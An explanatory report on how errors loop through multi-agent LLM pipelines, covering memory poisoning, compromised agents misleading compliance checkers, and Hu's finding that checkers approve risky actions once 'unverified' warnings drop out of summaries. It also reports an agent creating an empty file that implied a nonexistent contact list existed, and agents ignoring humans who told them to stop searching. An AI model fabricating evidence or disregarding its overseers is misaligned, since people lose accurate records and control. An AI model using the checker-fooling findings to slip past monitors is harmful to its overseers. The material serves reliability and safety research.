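# Feedback loops in automated decision pipelines: how planning, execution, oversight and memory can reinforce a corrupted state

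## The pipeline, its shared record and what a corrupted state is

An automated decision pipeline is a repeated sequence of automated steps in which each step works from what earlier steps produced. Retailers use such pipelines to reorder stock, insurers to sort claims, and telecommunications companies to move traffic away from failed hardware. For a long time the steps were fixed programs. Developers now also build pipelines from agents, which are programs that read a situation, choose an action and can use tools such as a database or an ordering system. The agents in this report usually run on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

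Because the sequence repeats, each round's records become part of the next round's input. This is mostly useful, since a stock planner, for example, doesn't have to start from nothing every Monday. But a wrong figure can also shape a plan that leads to an action, and the stored account of that action then carries the figure into the next plan, now with an approval attached. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output returns as its input.

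### Four roles and one record

A single agent plans, acts through the available tools, observes the outcome and repeats the cycle. This description comes from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared for Australia's industry department. A pipeline with several agents divides the cycle into roles. The planner turns inputs and stored information into a plan. The executor carries out the plan by calling tools or other systems. The checker, also called a compliance agent, critic or monitor, compares an action with rules and approves or refuses it. The memory stores results of one round and supplies them to later rounds. It need not be an agent, since a database table or a text file is enough. One program can fill two or three of the other roles.

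Roles pass information to each other in handoffs, and tools send back receipts, which are messages reporting that an action succeeded or failed. Handoffs often shorten or rephrase information, and they can mislead even when every statement in them is true. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "now stable", meaning that it is within technical limits but still too fragile for a full load. The agent that drafts public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents that power is back. Demand surges and the substation fails again.

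The record is everything the pipeline has written down about the world and its own actions, including its memory. The world is the actual state of affairs the record describes, such as boxes on a shelf, rows in a supplier's database or money in an account. Agents plan from the record because it is all they have until a new observation comes in. A corrupted state is a record that is wrong about the world, through accident or tampering, in a way that affects decisions.

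A misspelt colour in a product description is an error, but if no step uses the colour, no decision changes and the state is not corrupted under that definition. A bad outcome can also occur without a corrupted state. In another invented case from the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, a sales agent forecasts a 300% surge in demand for retro gaming consoles. An inventory agent responds to the forecast by placing massive orders, while a pricing agent responds by raising prices by 250%. The higher prices wipe out the demand just as the consoles arrive. Nothing in the case indicates that the forecast was wrong when the sales agent made it; the problem was that the other two agents acted on it without taking account of each other. But the forecast is wrong once demand falls, and if a memory kept it as the starting point for the next order, the pipeline would have corrupted its own record by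 changing the conditions that the record described.

### An order for 1,300 units

Suppose a retailer's true demand for one product is 1,000 units a week. The sales feed counts 300 of those sales twice, so the planner reads a demand of 1,300 and plans an order of that size. The executor prepares the order, and the checker tests it against three rules: the quantity must not exceed 110% of the forecast, the cost must fit the budget, and the supplier must be on the approved list. The forecast is 1,300, so the ceiling is 1,430 and the order passes the first rule. It also meets the other two. The executor sends the order, the supplier's system returns a receipt, and the memory stores the line "demand 1,300, order compliant, completed". The next plan starts from that line.

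Only the demand figure in the stored line is false. The retailer did complete the order, and the order did comply with the retailer's rules as written. Those two accurate statements make the false figure look like part of a finished, well-run transaction. The storeroom now holds 300 surplus units. If the retailer also computes its stock from the faulty feed, its books do not show the surplus, because 1,300 units came in and the feed shows 1,300 going out, which gives a computed stock of zero.

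The loop is distinct from the fault that started it. A feed that double-counts every week would produce a wrong order every week even in a pipeline with no memory. To test for a loop, suppose engineers repair the feed after the first order. The following week's sales figure is correct, but the planner still retrieves "demand 1,300" from memory. If the planner gives that figure any weight, the error continues after the fault is fixed. How much of the error remains depends on the loop factor, the number by which one full round multiplies an error in the record. Below 1 the error fades, at 1 it persists, and above 1 it grows.

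The stored line lacks provenance and a verification status, both of which a more careful record would contain. Provenance is the recorded origin of a claim and the steps by which it reached its present form. Without it, a reader cannot tell that the 1,300 came from a sales feed rather than, say, a signed customer contract. A verification status is a mark on a claim showing whether anyone has verified it, which means comparing it with evidence that does not derive from the claim. An approval may or may not include verification. The word "compliant" does not show that the demand figure was verified, because it describes the order. An outside measurement, meaning an observation of the world that the pipeline's own record and actions did not produce, could settle the demand figure. For example, a clerk could stand at the door and count the units that customers carry out.

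### Failures that resemble the loop

In a one-way cascade, an error passes from agent to agent and does damage at each step, but does not return to where it began. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues gives an invented example, again from a supply chain. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A procurement agent places rush orders for materials for 105,000 units. A production agent, which receives both the forecast and confirmation that the materials are coming, rearranges the factory and books overtime. A logistics agent reserves trucks and extra warehouse space in three states. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions.

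The tenfold error makes this example more dramatic than the retailer's surplus of 300, but the failure is structurally simpler. Nothing returns to the forecasting agent, so a correct reading of the next sales report would produce a correct forecast, although the company would still owe the bills for the bad quarter. The cascade would become a loop if the company stored the inflated purchases as demand history and the forecasting agent later used that history. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads work on agent security at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives a similar example in his talk *Agentic Security* (2026). A detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack, and other agents accept the alert and begin shutting down services and isolating parts of the network. As he describes it, the error runs in one direction, but it would become a loop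 if the detection agent then took the resulting outages as further signs of an attack.

People also say an agent is "stuck in a loop" when it repeats a step without making progress, for instance by resending a request because no receipt arrived. The 2025 report from Reid and colleagues lists "conversational loops" between agents among the communication failures that can derail a task. This is a different problem and probably easier to notice. A stalled agent's record can be accurate, and its work visibly fails to get done, whereas the retailer's pipeline finishes every round on time.

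Gradual drift is harder to distinguish from the feedback loop, and in practice the two can overlap. In the 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues use "shared-understanding drift" for cases in which agents adapt to one another until their common vocabulary, conventions and treatment of files no longer match the facts or the original task. On their account, pure drift has no initial error that an investigator could identify. At the retailer, agents might slowly come to use "demand" for units ordered instead of units sold, with each exchange making sense to the agents involved. The ordering example does have an initial error, the double count, which someone with the right logs could find.

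Their main example of drift nevertheless began with a specific falsehood and resembles the loop discussed here. It comes from the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage's project AI Digest. Agents from several companies share a chat and a file system, and each has a computer, an email account and a persistent memory. In mid-2025, four of these agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist and asked another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an export of the list, rather than reporting that there was no list. Agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find, and each spent more than eight hours on the search before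 a person stopped them.

This is one episode, which Reid and colleagues retell from another source, and the models are more than a year old. No checker was involved, and the harm was wasted time. Still, it really happened to working agents, and it clearly shows the important link, in which a file that one agent produced because of a false claim became the evidence for that claim.

Memory poisoning is the planting of false or misleading content in an agent's memory so that the agent treats it as true in later tasks. OWASP's list of agent risks has separate entries for memory poisoning (ASI06) and cascading failures. The separation is sensible because a false figure can also enter a record without tampering, for example through a faulty sales feed, and once "demand 1,300" is in memory, the planner handles it the same way however it got there. A planted entry can also do harm without a loop,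 if the pipeline reads it but never writes back anything derived from it. The two topics overlap because a planted entry can keep shaping plans for a long time. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, a security vendor's glossary page, counts poisoned memory among the patterns of cascading failure when it still influences new plans after its source has gone.

A feedback loop can form without stored memory. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated trading programs sold as prices fell and their selling pushed prices down further. The programs affected one another through market prices, which all of them could read. Conversation between agents can also create a loop. Reid and colleagues describe in 2025 how agreement within a group of agents can reinforce itself, because each agent that accepts a claim adds to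 the pressure on those that have not, even if none of them had much confidence in the claim at first. Memory adds persistence, because a stored entry remains after the market closes or the conversation ends.

### Published accounts of the risk

OWASP is a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common security risks in software. On 9 December 2025 OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, developed with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The eighth entry, ASI08, is Cascading Failures. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarise it in the announcement post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, as "False signals cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact". In his slides, Sotiropoulos describes a single fault or malicious event spreading across connected agents, whose chained actions amplify the harm. The entry therefore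 covers accidents as well as attacks, which matters here because the retailer's case involves no attacker.

The evidence that ASI08, cascading failures, reflects lived experience rather than theory is weaker than for some of the other risks, though the announcement presents all ten this way. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a named incident for six of the ten entries, including an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini for ASI06, but none for ASI08.

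Guidance for banks shows most clearly how the loop runs through the checker. FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, maintains a catalogue of AI risks for financial services. Its entry *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations* includes a scenario in which a compromised trading agent supplies compliance agents with false market data or false risk assessments, and the compliance agents then approve trades that break the firm's risk limits. The compliance agents and their rules are intact, but the agents apply those rules to false data, much as the retailer's checker applies a sensible 110% rule to a forecast that is 30% too high. FINOS also warns that a compromised agent can corrupt databases and other stores that several kinds of agent rely on, so that all of them make systematic errors. These are scenarios, not reported events, and the entry deals only with compromised agents. The mechanism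 does not seem to require a compromise, however, because a trading agent with a broken data feed would mislead the compliance agents just as effectively.

The two Gradient Institute reports treat the problem as one of reliability rather than security. In 2025, Reid and colleagues argued that a human colleague might question a tenfold jump in demand, whereas an agent based on a language model typically accepts the figure as a valid premise for its own work. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues had added that a fabrication that agents come to treat as fact affects more than one task, because it degrades the record that other agents and people later rely on. Of the accounts described here, this comes closest to describing the full loop.

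Evidence in the 2026 framework suggests that a planner, executor, checker and memory working as four separate agents is more a model for reasoning than a description of the typical deployment. The framework's account of current practice is based on consultations with a selection of firms, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups that sell agents. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design, with the main exception being coding tools that hand sub-tasks to worker agents. Customer-facing systems with several stages often have only one agent active at a time and pass on the original request in full, which leaves less room for a handoff to distort it. Shared records are more widespread than connected agents. Through the same consultations, Reid and colleagues also found productivity agents, each working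 for a different employee, that may encounter one another through the documents, calendars and codebases their users share.

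## How a wrong plan survives execution

The executor in the retailer's pipeline gets an instruction to order 1,300 units from an approved supplier. It looks up the product code, fills in the order form and sends it. Even if it does all of this correctly, the order is still wrong, because the quantity was wrong in the instruction. To find the mistake, the executor would have to check its instructions against another source, such as the sales feed, which it isn't assigned to read.

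In common designs, execution depends on the plan. Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, examined three open-source frameworks in which a planner splits a request into sub-tasks, other agents write code for each one, and an executor runs it. They observe that the planner's output directly guides later agents and largely determines whether the whole system succeeds.

An executor could stop and ask for clarification, but a model that asks when it receives a request directly may not ask when it has a role in a pipeline. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with travel and trading requests that had more than one reasonable reading, such as a trip to a city whose name several places share. OpenAI's GPT-4o asked for clarification every time it received the requests directly. When the same model ran in pipelines where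 a front agent turned the request into instructions for other agents, the front agent picked a reading and carried on in every trial of all four scenarios. In two of the scenarios, later agents also had enough information to notice the ambiguity, but they went ahead too. Each scenario ran only three times, and the prompts never mentioned clarification, so a one-line instruction might well change the result.

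A wrong plan can also be hard to recognise when it arrives. If a product sells 1,000 units a week, an order for 1,300 is unremarkable. It could reflect a holiday or a promotion, and the executor has no evidence against it yet.

### What a receipt establishes

If the supplier's receipt is genuine, it shows that the supplier's system accepted an order for 1,300 units. It does not show whether the units have left the supplier, whether they have reached the storeroom, or whether the retailer needed them. A delivery note could show a few days later whether the units were sent and whether they arrived. No receipt from the supplier or the warehouse can show whether the retailer needed them, because neither the supplier nor the warehouse measures the retailer's demand.

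In an early experiment, an agent clearly mixed up ordering and delivery. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. The agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2 and ordered goods from suppliers by email. The goods arrived some days later, and a second email announced them. A sub-agent did the physical work, such as moving goods from storage into the machine. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth over five runs, about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task.

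In its shortest run, however, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the same model acted as though its orders had arrived when they had not, and told the sub-agent to stock the machine with them. The resulting errors pointed to the mistake, but the agent misread them. It announced a "critical system failure", declared the business closed and, when the daily fee kept coming out of its account, tried to contact the FBI.

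Backlund and Petersson also noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked the sub-agent what it had done, while the other models generally assigned a task and did not follow up. Those models therefore planned their next steps without even confirmation that the task had been done.

All of these models are long out of date. A much newer benchmark, *AutoVend* (2026), gives one agent 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse, and charges for every restocking visit. Four of the five language-model agents tested did worse than a conventional rule-based inventory method. This shows that agents still have difficulty keeping track of stock over long periods, but not that these agents made the same delivery mistake.

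### How much later agents repair

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements of a planner, executor and checker working in sequence. The pipeline answered multiple-choice questions. The planner answered first. The executor received the question and the planner's answer, then gave its own. The critic, a checker that could replace an answer as well as judge it, received the question and both earlier answers and made the final choice.

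Barrak used three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet (listed as version 3.5 in one part of the paper and 4 in others). Barrak assigned them to the three roles in eight configurations, some using one model for every role and others mixing models. The questions came from three benchmarks: 127 on programming from PythonIO, 283 on formal logic from LogiQA and 263 from AGIEval, which draws on standardised exams.

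With an answer key, Barrak could classify what each agent did:

- A repair occurs when an agent replaces the previous agent's wrong answer with the right one.
- Harm occurs when an agent replaces a right answer with a wrong one.
- If the final answer is wrong, the origin of the error is the critic when the executor was right, the executor when the planner was right and the executor was not, and the planner when both were wrong.

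The table gives the share of wrong answers for each model as planner and when it worked alone.

| Benchmark | Model | Wrong as planner (%) | Wrong alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| AGIEval | Claude Sonnet | 13.4 | 41.8 |
| AGIEval | GPT-4o | 40.5 | 56.3 |
| PythonIO | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| PythonIO | Claude Sonnet | 3.9 | 46.5 |
| PythonIO | GPT-4o | 11.0 | 30.7 |
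| LogiQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| LogiQA | Claude Sonnet | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| LogiQA | GPT-4o | 28.6 | 32.5 |

Barrak concludes that most failures the pipeline could not recover from began with the planner, and that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure. This may be true, but the rule for assigning origins overstates the evidence for it. If the correct answer is C, and the planner answers A, the executor B and the critic D, the rule attributes the failure to the planner, even though the executor made a different mistake and so did not inherit the planner's. The rule also attributes the failure to the planner when a question was too hard for all three agents. To separate inherited errors from shared difficulty, the same executor would have to answer the same question with and without the planner's wrong answer.

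The published repair and harm rates are probably percentages of all answers, right and wrong. As executors, Claude repaired 10.0%, GPT-4o 2.3% and Gemini 1.3%. As critics, GPT-4o repaired 5.2%, Claude 3.0% and Gemini 2.7%. Harm rates ranged from 0.25% to 1.9%. The repair rates cannot be percentages of only the wrong answers each agent received, because they would be too low to explain the results on AGIEval. GPT-4o's first answers there were wrong about 40% of the time, but with GPT-4o as planner, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, only 9.1% of final answers were wrong, so the later agents must have corrected roughly three quarters of the errors. The published rates may also cover AGIEval alone, because each one matches a whole number of answers on that benchmark (for example, 79 out of 789 for Claude as executor).

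If so, the rates are also weak evidence of which model is better at repairing errors. Claude had more errors to repair because it sometimes worked directly after GPT-4o, the weakest planner, which Gemini never did as executor.

Recovery varied with the task. On LogiQA, the same mixed configuration removed only about a third of GPT-4o's planning errors and finished with 80.6% correct. Gemini, the critic in that pipeline, got 84.5% when given only the question, slightly better than it did after seeing two earlier answers. This comparison is the closest the study comes to measuring inheritance, but the gap is about 11 questions out of 283, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily.

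Barrak also compared a plain pipeline, in which agents passed along a one-letter answer, with an "accountable" one that validated each answer and passed it on in a consistent format. Accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two. The largest gain, from 61.4% to 97.6%, was on PythonIO with Claude in all three roles. On LogiQA, no configuration in the results table gained as much as four points. The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model and took much longer.

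Better handoffs probably don't explain the large gain on PythonIO. Claude as planner was already right about 96% of the time before any handoff, while Claude alone was right 53.5% of the time. A difference in the prompt or answer format seems a more likely cause.

The study also made repair easier than it would be at the retailer. Its "plan" was a first answer to a question that the executor could also read, whereas the retailer's executor gets the order quantity without the sales data behind it. In the study, nobody placed an order, no tool returned a receipt, and no memory carried the answer into another round.

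### The advantage of the first plan

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, studied plans in the ordinary sense, using an agent that answers research questions by searching the web. The agent keeps a written memory of its plan and the facts it has confirmed, and it can clear a cluttered conversation history and continue from that memory alone. The researchers took runs that had succeeded and altered memory entries by hand.

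When Zhu and colleagues altered the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the new version to the end without objection. When they altered a confirmed fact several steps after the agent had stored it, the agent often noticed, because the search results behind the fact were still in its conversation. If the agent had cleared its history in between, it never noticed. Their explanation for the first result is that the agent had not yet gathered any evidence to check the plan against.

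Zhu and colleagues give no counts, and they altered a plan in the first case but facts in the other two, so timing was not the only difference. The agent's silent adoption of the altered plan is more striking because its instructions described the initial plan as a draft and warned against sticking to a flawed one. Its acceptance of altered facts after its history was cleared is less striking, because it then received a message to trust its memory and not repeat completed work. Zhu and colleagues call the altered facts undetectable in principle at this stage, which seems too strong because the agent could search the web again.

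In one example from Zhu and colleagues, an agent without their memory tools had to identify a company, then a city, then a band from that city, and so on. On its fifth turn it settled on Coca-Cola and therefore Atlanta, but the correct answers were Bumble Bee Seafoods and San Diego. It spent more than thirty turns looking for a song that fitted Coca-Cola, though none existed, and gave up on turn 47. The searches ran correctly and their empty results were evidence against Coca-Cola, but the agent responded by changing its queries. Zhu and colleagues chose this example to show the benefit of their tools, with which the same model found the answer.

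*Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on when feedback corrects a wrong plan. Agents were given 112 tasks, such as judging whether a financial product was worth buying. Biased material tilted the agent's first plan towards a particular recommendation, but the agent's tools could return evidence against it. The first round of feedback corrected 46% of the tilted plans, the second corrected 13% of those left, and the third corrected 7% of the remainder, so about 44% survived all three.

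The falling rates alone don't prove that the first round is special, because the plans that reach the third round may just be the hard cases. Zang and colleagues therefore blocked correction in one round at a time. Blocking it in the first round raised the share of biased final decisions by 29.9 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the second and 3.8 for the third. They also introduced the same material at different times, with the same number of feedback rounds afterwards. The material determined the final decision more often when it came before planning (43.5% of cases) than when it came after the third round (29.9%).

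Part of the reason is that the agent rereads its own earlier plans. Replacing the earlier passages that supported the bias with neutral text reduced the 43.5% to 27.2%. Mildly biased first plans led to a biased decision in 45.1% of cases and strongly biased ones in 37.4%, apparently because a strong bias conflicted more openly with the task. An overcount of 30% is closer to the mild kind. The biases in these experiments were deliberate. An accidental error may persist more or less often, but rereading an earlier plan would have much the same effect.

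A pipeline can keep to a commitment despite plain evidence against it. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues built a trading pipeline with an analyst, a strategy planner and an agent that issued the trades. The user began with a flawed directive, either never to sell or to hold a stock because another company was about to buy the firm. Over the next rounds, news and prices contradicted the directive. The pipeline's main objective was to protect the user's capital, ahead of following the directive.

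Only one of 12 runs changed course early. Four of the six runs with the "never sell" directive never sold. Other runs switched late, typically after heavy losses and in response to an unmistakable event such as a trading halt or a confirmed crash. The directive also led the analyst to present pessimistic news as neutral, so the analysis that reached the planner was missing some of the evidence against the directive.

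The error here came from the user, not the planner, and an agent that obeys "under any circumstances" is arguably doing as it was told. The ranking of the objectives only partly weakens that defence. A planner's instruction probably carries less authority than a user's explicit order, so the executor in the retailer's pipeline might abandon a wrong plan sooner.

### New errors on top of the old one

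An agent's earlier mistakes can also make its later work less accurate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The plan was complete and correct, so any failure came from execution. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

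To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with histories with a chosen proportion of errors. Even after a flawless history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the proportion of errors rose. These extra errors were new mistakes, because the measure counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

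Self-conditioning persisted in larger models but not in models that reason at length before answering, and *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the finding in the same way. Self-conditioning is therefore probably a minor concern for a pipeline that uses such reasoning models. Reasoning would not remove an inherited error, though. A model that adds correctly to a wrong total gets another wrong total, and an executor that correctly calculates the cost of 1,300 units still orders 300 too many.

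### When execution corrects a plan

Feedback from execution rescues some plans. Lu and colleagues tested multiple frameworks on 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling, and for one of them, TaskWeaver, they measured success against the number of iterations allowed. No task succeeded within two iterations. The success rate rose quickly between the third and the tenth, and further iterations added little. This rise overstates how often the planner revised a faulty plan, because it also includes repairs to faulty code, and some tasks may need several steps anyway. Some planners repeated the same failed sub-task until they ran out of attempts.

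Mistakes are easier to catch in code because they often stop the program and quickly produce an error message about the step that failed. The agent still has to interpret the message correctly. In one failure that Lu and colleagues describe, an agent asked for a column of data and got an error because the column's name contained an extra space. It then tried to fetch the whole row, got an empty table and kept failing until it reached the limit.

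When a wrong plan doesn't cause a crash, correcting it depends on evidence that contradicts it. Zang and colleagues found that 58.8% of decisions were biased when the tools returned no contrary evidence, 43.5% when agents retrieved what they could find themselves, and fewer still when the tools returned all the relevant evidence. The timing results suggest that contrary evidence helps most in the first round, and the altered-memory test suggests that it must remain available for comparison.

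The retailer's order meets few of these conditions. It produces no error message, and the executor has no tool that returns the true demand. If the supplier had only 1,100 units in stock, its system would reject the order and the planner would have to revise the plan, perhaps by ordering 1,100 units there and 200 from a second approved supplier. The planner would have used real feedback to correct the plan successfully, but the retailer would still receive 1,300 units.

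## What a checker's approval does and does not show

The retailer's checker approved the order for 1,300 units before the executor sent it. Anyone who later reads "order compliant" in the stored line may take it as a second opinion, because a separate agent examined the order. The value of that opinion depends on what the checker compared the order with.

### Three questions behind one approval

A checker can answer up to three questions about a proposed action:

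- Does the action fit the rules?
- Does it fit the record?
- Is the record true?

The retailer's supplier and budget rules address the first question, and the 110% rule addresses the second, since the forecast is part of the record. No rule addresses the third. To answer it, the checker would need an outside measurement, such as the clerk's count of units leaving the shop.

The 110% rule catches orders that are too large relative to the forecast, such as when an executor types 13,000 instead of 1,300 or a planner pads the order by a fifth. It can't detect an error in the forecast itself, because the planner takes the order quantity from that forecast. An order for 5,000 units on a forecast of 5,000 passes the rule just as an order for 1,000 on a forecast of 1,000 does, whether or not the forecast is right. The budget rule would probably stop the order for 5,000, but the checker would still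 miss forecast errors that keep the order within budget.

A more reliable checker would not close the gap, though it can improve results. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles and planning problems, including graph colouring, which requires assigning colours to points in a network so that no two connected points match. When GPT-4 checked and revised its own solutions, performance fell in almost every domain, largely because it kept rejecting valid answers. Performance rose substantially when a conventional program checked the solutions instead.

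GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models would probably check such puzzles much better. The more lasting reason for the program's advantage is that it examined every connection in the graph, and the graph contained everything that mattered. If someone had left a connection out, the program would have approved colourings that break the rule in the actual network. Even with a flawless checker of this kind, we can answer only the second question.

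### When "unverified" drops out of a handoff

Many checkers are further removed from the actual events than that program, because they read a summary of the record. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured what happens when a summary keeps a claim but drops the warning that nobody has verified it. Hu calls this verification-status laundering. A summariser can cause it without any attacker, simply by shortening the text.

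The claims in the study concern authorisation. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that a checker should refuse or pass to a human unless their authorisation has been verified. Examples include giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard and issuing a customer a $480 refund. Another 16 actions were safe and routine, such as restarting a test server that was returning errors. Hu left out plainly harmful actions because a capable checker would refuse them whatever the accompanying note contained.

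Each checker saw every action under four conditions, which differed only in the note.

| Condition | Note about authorisation |
|---|---|
| No claim | None |
| Marker visible | "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" |
| Marker lost | "this action is authorized" |
| Explicitly verified | "VERIFIED: this action is authorized" |

Eleven models served as checkers. Nine were small open-weight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, ran on their developers' servers. For the open-weight models, Hu recorded the probability that the model would answer "approve" and averaged it across the actions. For the other two, Hu used the share of approvals among five sampled answers.

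The table gives approval of the risky actions, in per cent, for seven of the eleven.

| Checker | No claim | Marker visible | Marker lost | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 | 93.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
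| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Approval rates for the first five were between 38 and 93 percentage points higher without the warning marker. For most of them, the last two columns are nearly identical, which means that without it, a bare assertion of authorisation worked about as well as an explicit statement that someone had verified it.

The remaining six checkers, two of which are in the table, approved most of the risky actions even with the marker in place, so losing the marker hardly matters for them. Qwen2.5-3B is the oddest case. It approved 4% of the risky actions when the note made no claim, and 99% when the note made a claim and labelled it unverified.

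The "marker lost" note omits the source of the claim as well as the word "unverified", which weakens the comparison. Hu tested wordings separately on three of the checkers. With Qwen2.5-14B, attributing the claim to the requester left approval at 87%, compared with 16% for "unverified". With Llama-3.1-8B, attribution alone reduced approval to 19%, so naming the source does seem to lower approval for some checkers. An explicit warning reduced approval to zero in all three.

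The marker also made some checkers less willing to approve safe actions. Llama-3.1-8B approved 70% of them without the marker and 40% with it. Part of the fall in approvals of risky actions therefore came from a general reluctance to approve, which an operator might not want.

Hu's handwritten actions may also exaggerate the effect, because Hu chose them to depend on authorisation. On the unsafe half of ATBench, a collection of agent tool calls that Hu did not write, approval averaged 53% with no claim, 63% with a claim marked unverified and 74% with the same claim unmarked. Removing the marker still raised approval by 11 percentage points, but this is much less than the increase for the handwritten actions.

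How a frontier model would do as a checker is an open question. Hu did not test the strongest current models in that role, and nine of the eleven models tested had 14 billion parameters or fewer. But the effect is not limited to older models, since the most recent of the eleven, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, showed the largest shift.

### Where the warning gets lost

These results would matter little if handoffs kept the warning, so Hu tested whether they do. Hu gave claims marked as unverified to summarisers, which rewrite a note for the next agent, and to memory compressors, which shorten it for storage. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then judged whether each output still conveyed that nobody had verified the claim. The judges did not know which component had produced each output, and they agreed on more than 90% of the outputs.

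The five summarisers dropped the warning in 10–13% of 60 summaries, depending on which of the two judges assessed them. Most of the losses came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which dropped the warning in five to seven of its 12 summaries. Mistral-7B dropped it once, and the other three never did.

Memory compression lost the warning much more often than summarising did. Across 250 notes, the share that lost it ranged from 36% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B, yet Llama-3.1-8B was among the models that never lost it when summarising. This suggests that the pressure to be brief matters at least as much as the model's ability. A stored claim gains credibility partly through how later rounds interpret the shortened entry.

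Hu then connected the parts into a pipeline. An agent proposed an action in a note that marked a claim as unverified, Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised the note, Qwen2.5-7B compressed it for memory, and a separate checker decided whether to approve the action. Three different checkers approved 0% to 5% of the risky actions when the marker was intact, and 57% to 81% after the note had been summarised and compressed.

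Because Qwen2.5-1.5B was by far the worst summariser in the audit, Hu replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B for two of the checkers. The wording of the warning then survived 98% of the time, up from 59%, but the two checkers' risky approvals fell by only about ten percentage points, to 43% and 48%. The summaries typically put the authorisation in the main clause and moved the warning to the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." A careful human reader would notice the contradiction, but these checkers often approved anyway.

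When Hu added an "unverified" tag to the end of 15 notes that had lost their warnings, approval fell by 15 to 27 points, depending on the checker, but stayed far above its original level. The chain had also changed the length and tone of the notes, so the missing warnings probably explain only part of the rise in approval.

Telling checkers not to trust unverified claims had mixed results when Hu tried it on six open-weight models. The checkers were told to count authorisation only if someone had explicitly verified it, and otherwise to refuse or escalate. With this instruction, the 7B and 14B Qwen models no longer approved risky actions more often when the marker was missing than when it was present. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that difference grew. Llama-3.1-8B became so cautious that it rejected many safe requests even when the note described their authorisation as verified.

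A checker that always obeyed verification labels would refuse legitimate actions if the word "verified" were lost, and a memory compressor that drops "unverified" can presumably drop "verified" too. Hu recommends keeping the status as structured data attached to the claim, though the study does not include such a system.

The retailer's pipeline starts from a worse position than Hu's. The line "demand 1,300" never carried a warning, so every later agent receives it as in Hu's "marker lost" condition. Hu tested only claims of authorisation, and models may respond differently to sales figures. Still, it would be surprising if they were much less likely to accept an ordinary number than an unexplained permission to reset someone's password.

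### What an approval is worth as evidence

An approval is evidence that an action is safe only to the extent that the checker approves safe actions more often than risky ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio that updates the odds:

odds that the action is safe, after approval = odds before approval × (approval rate for safe actions ÷ approval rate for risky actions)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the approval provides no evidence that the action is safe. Hu reports the approval and rejection rates from the connected pipeline. The ratios and probabilities below are calculated from those rates and are not Hu's. The last column in each half of the table starts from a 50% chance that the action is safe.

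| Checker | Safe / risky approved, marker intact | Ratio | Chance safe if approved | Safe / risky approved, after the chain | Ratio | Chance safe if approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% / 5% | 8.6 | 90% | 100% / 81% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% / 4% | 13 | 93% | 100% / 67% | 1.5 | 60% |
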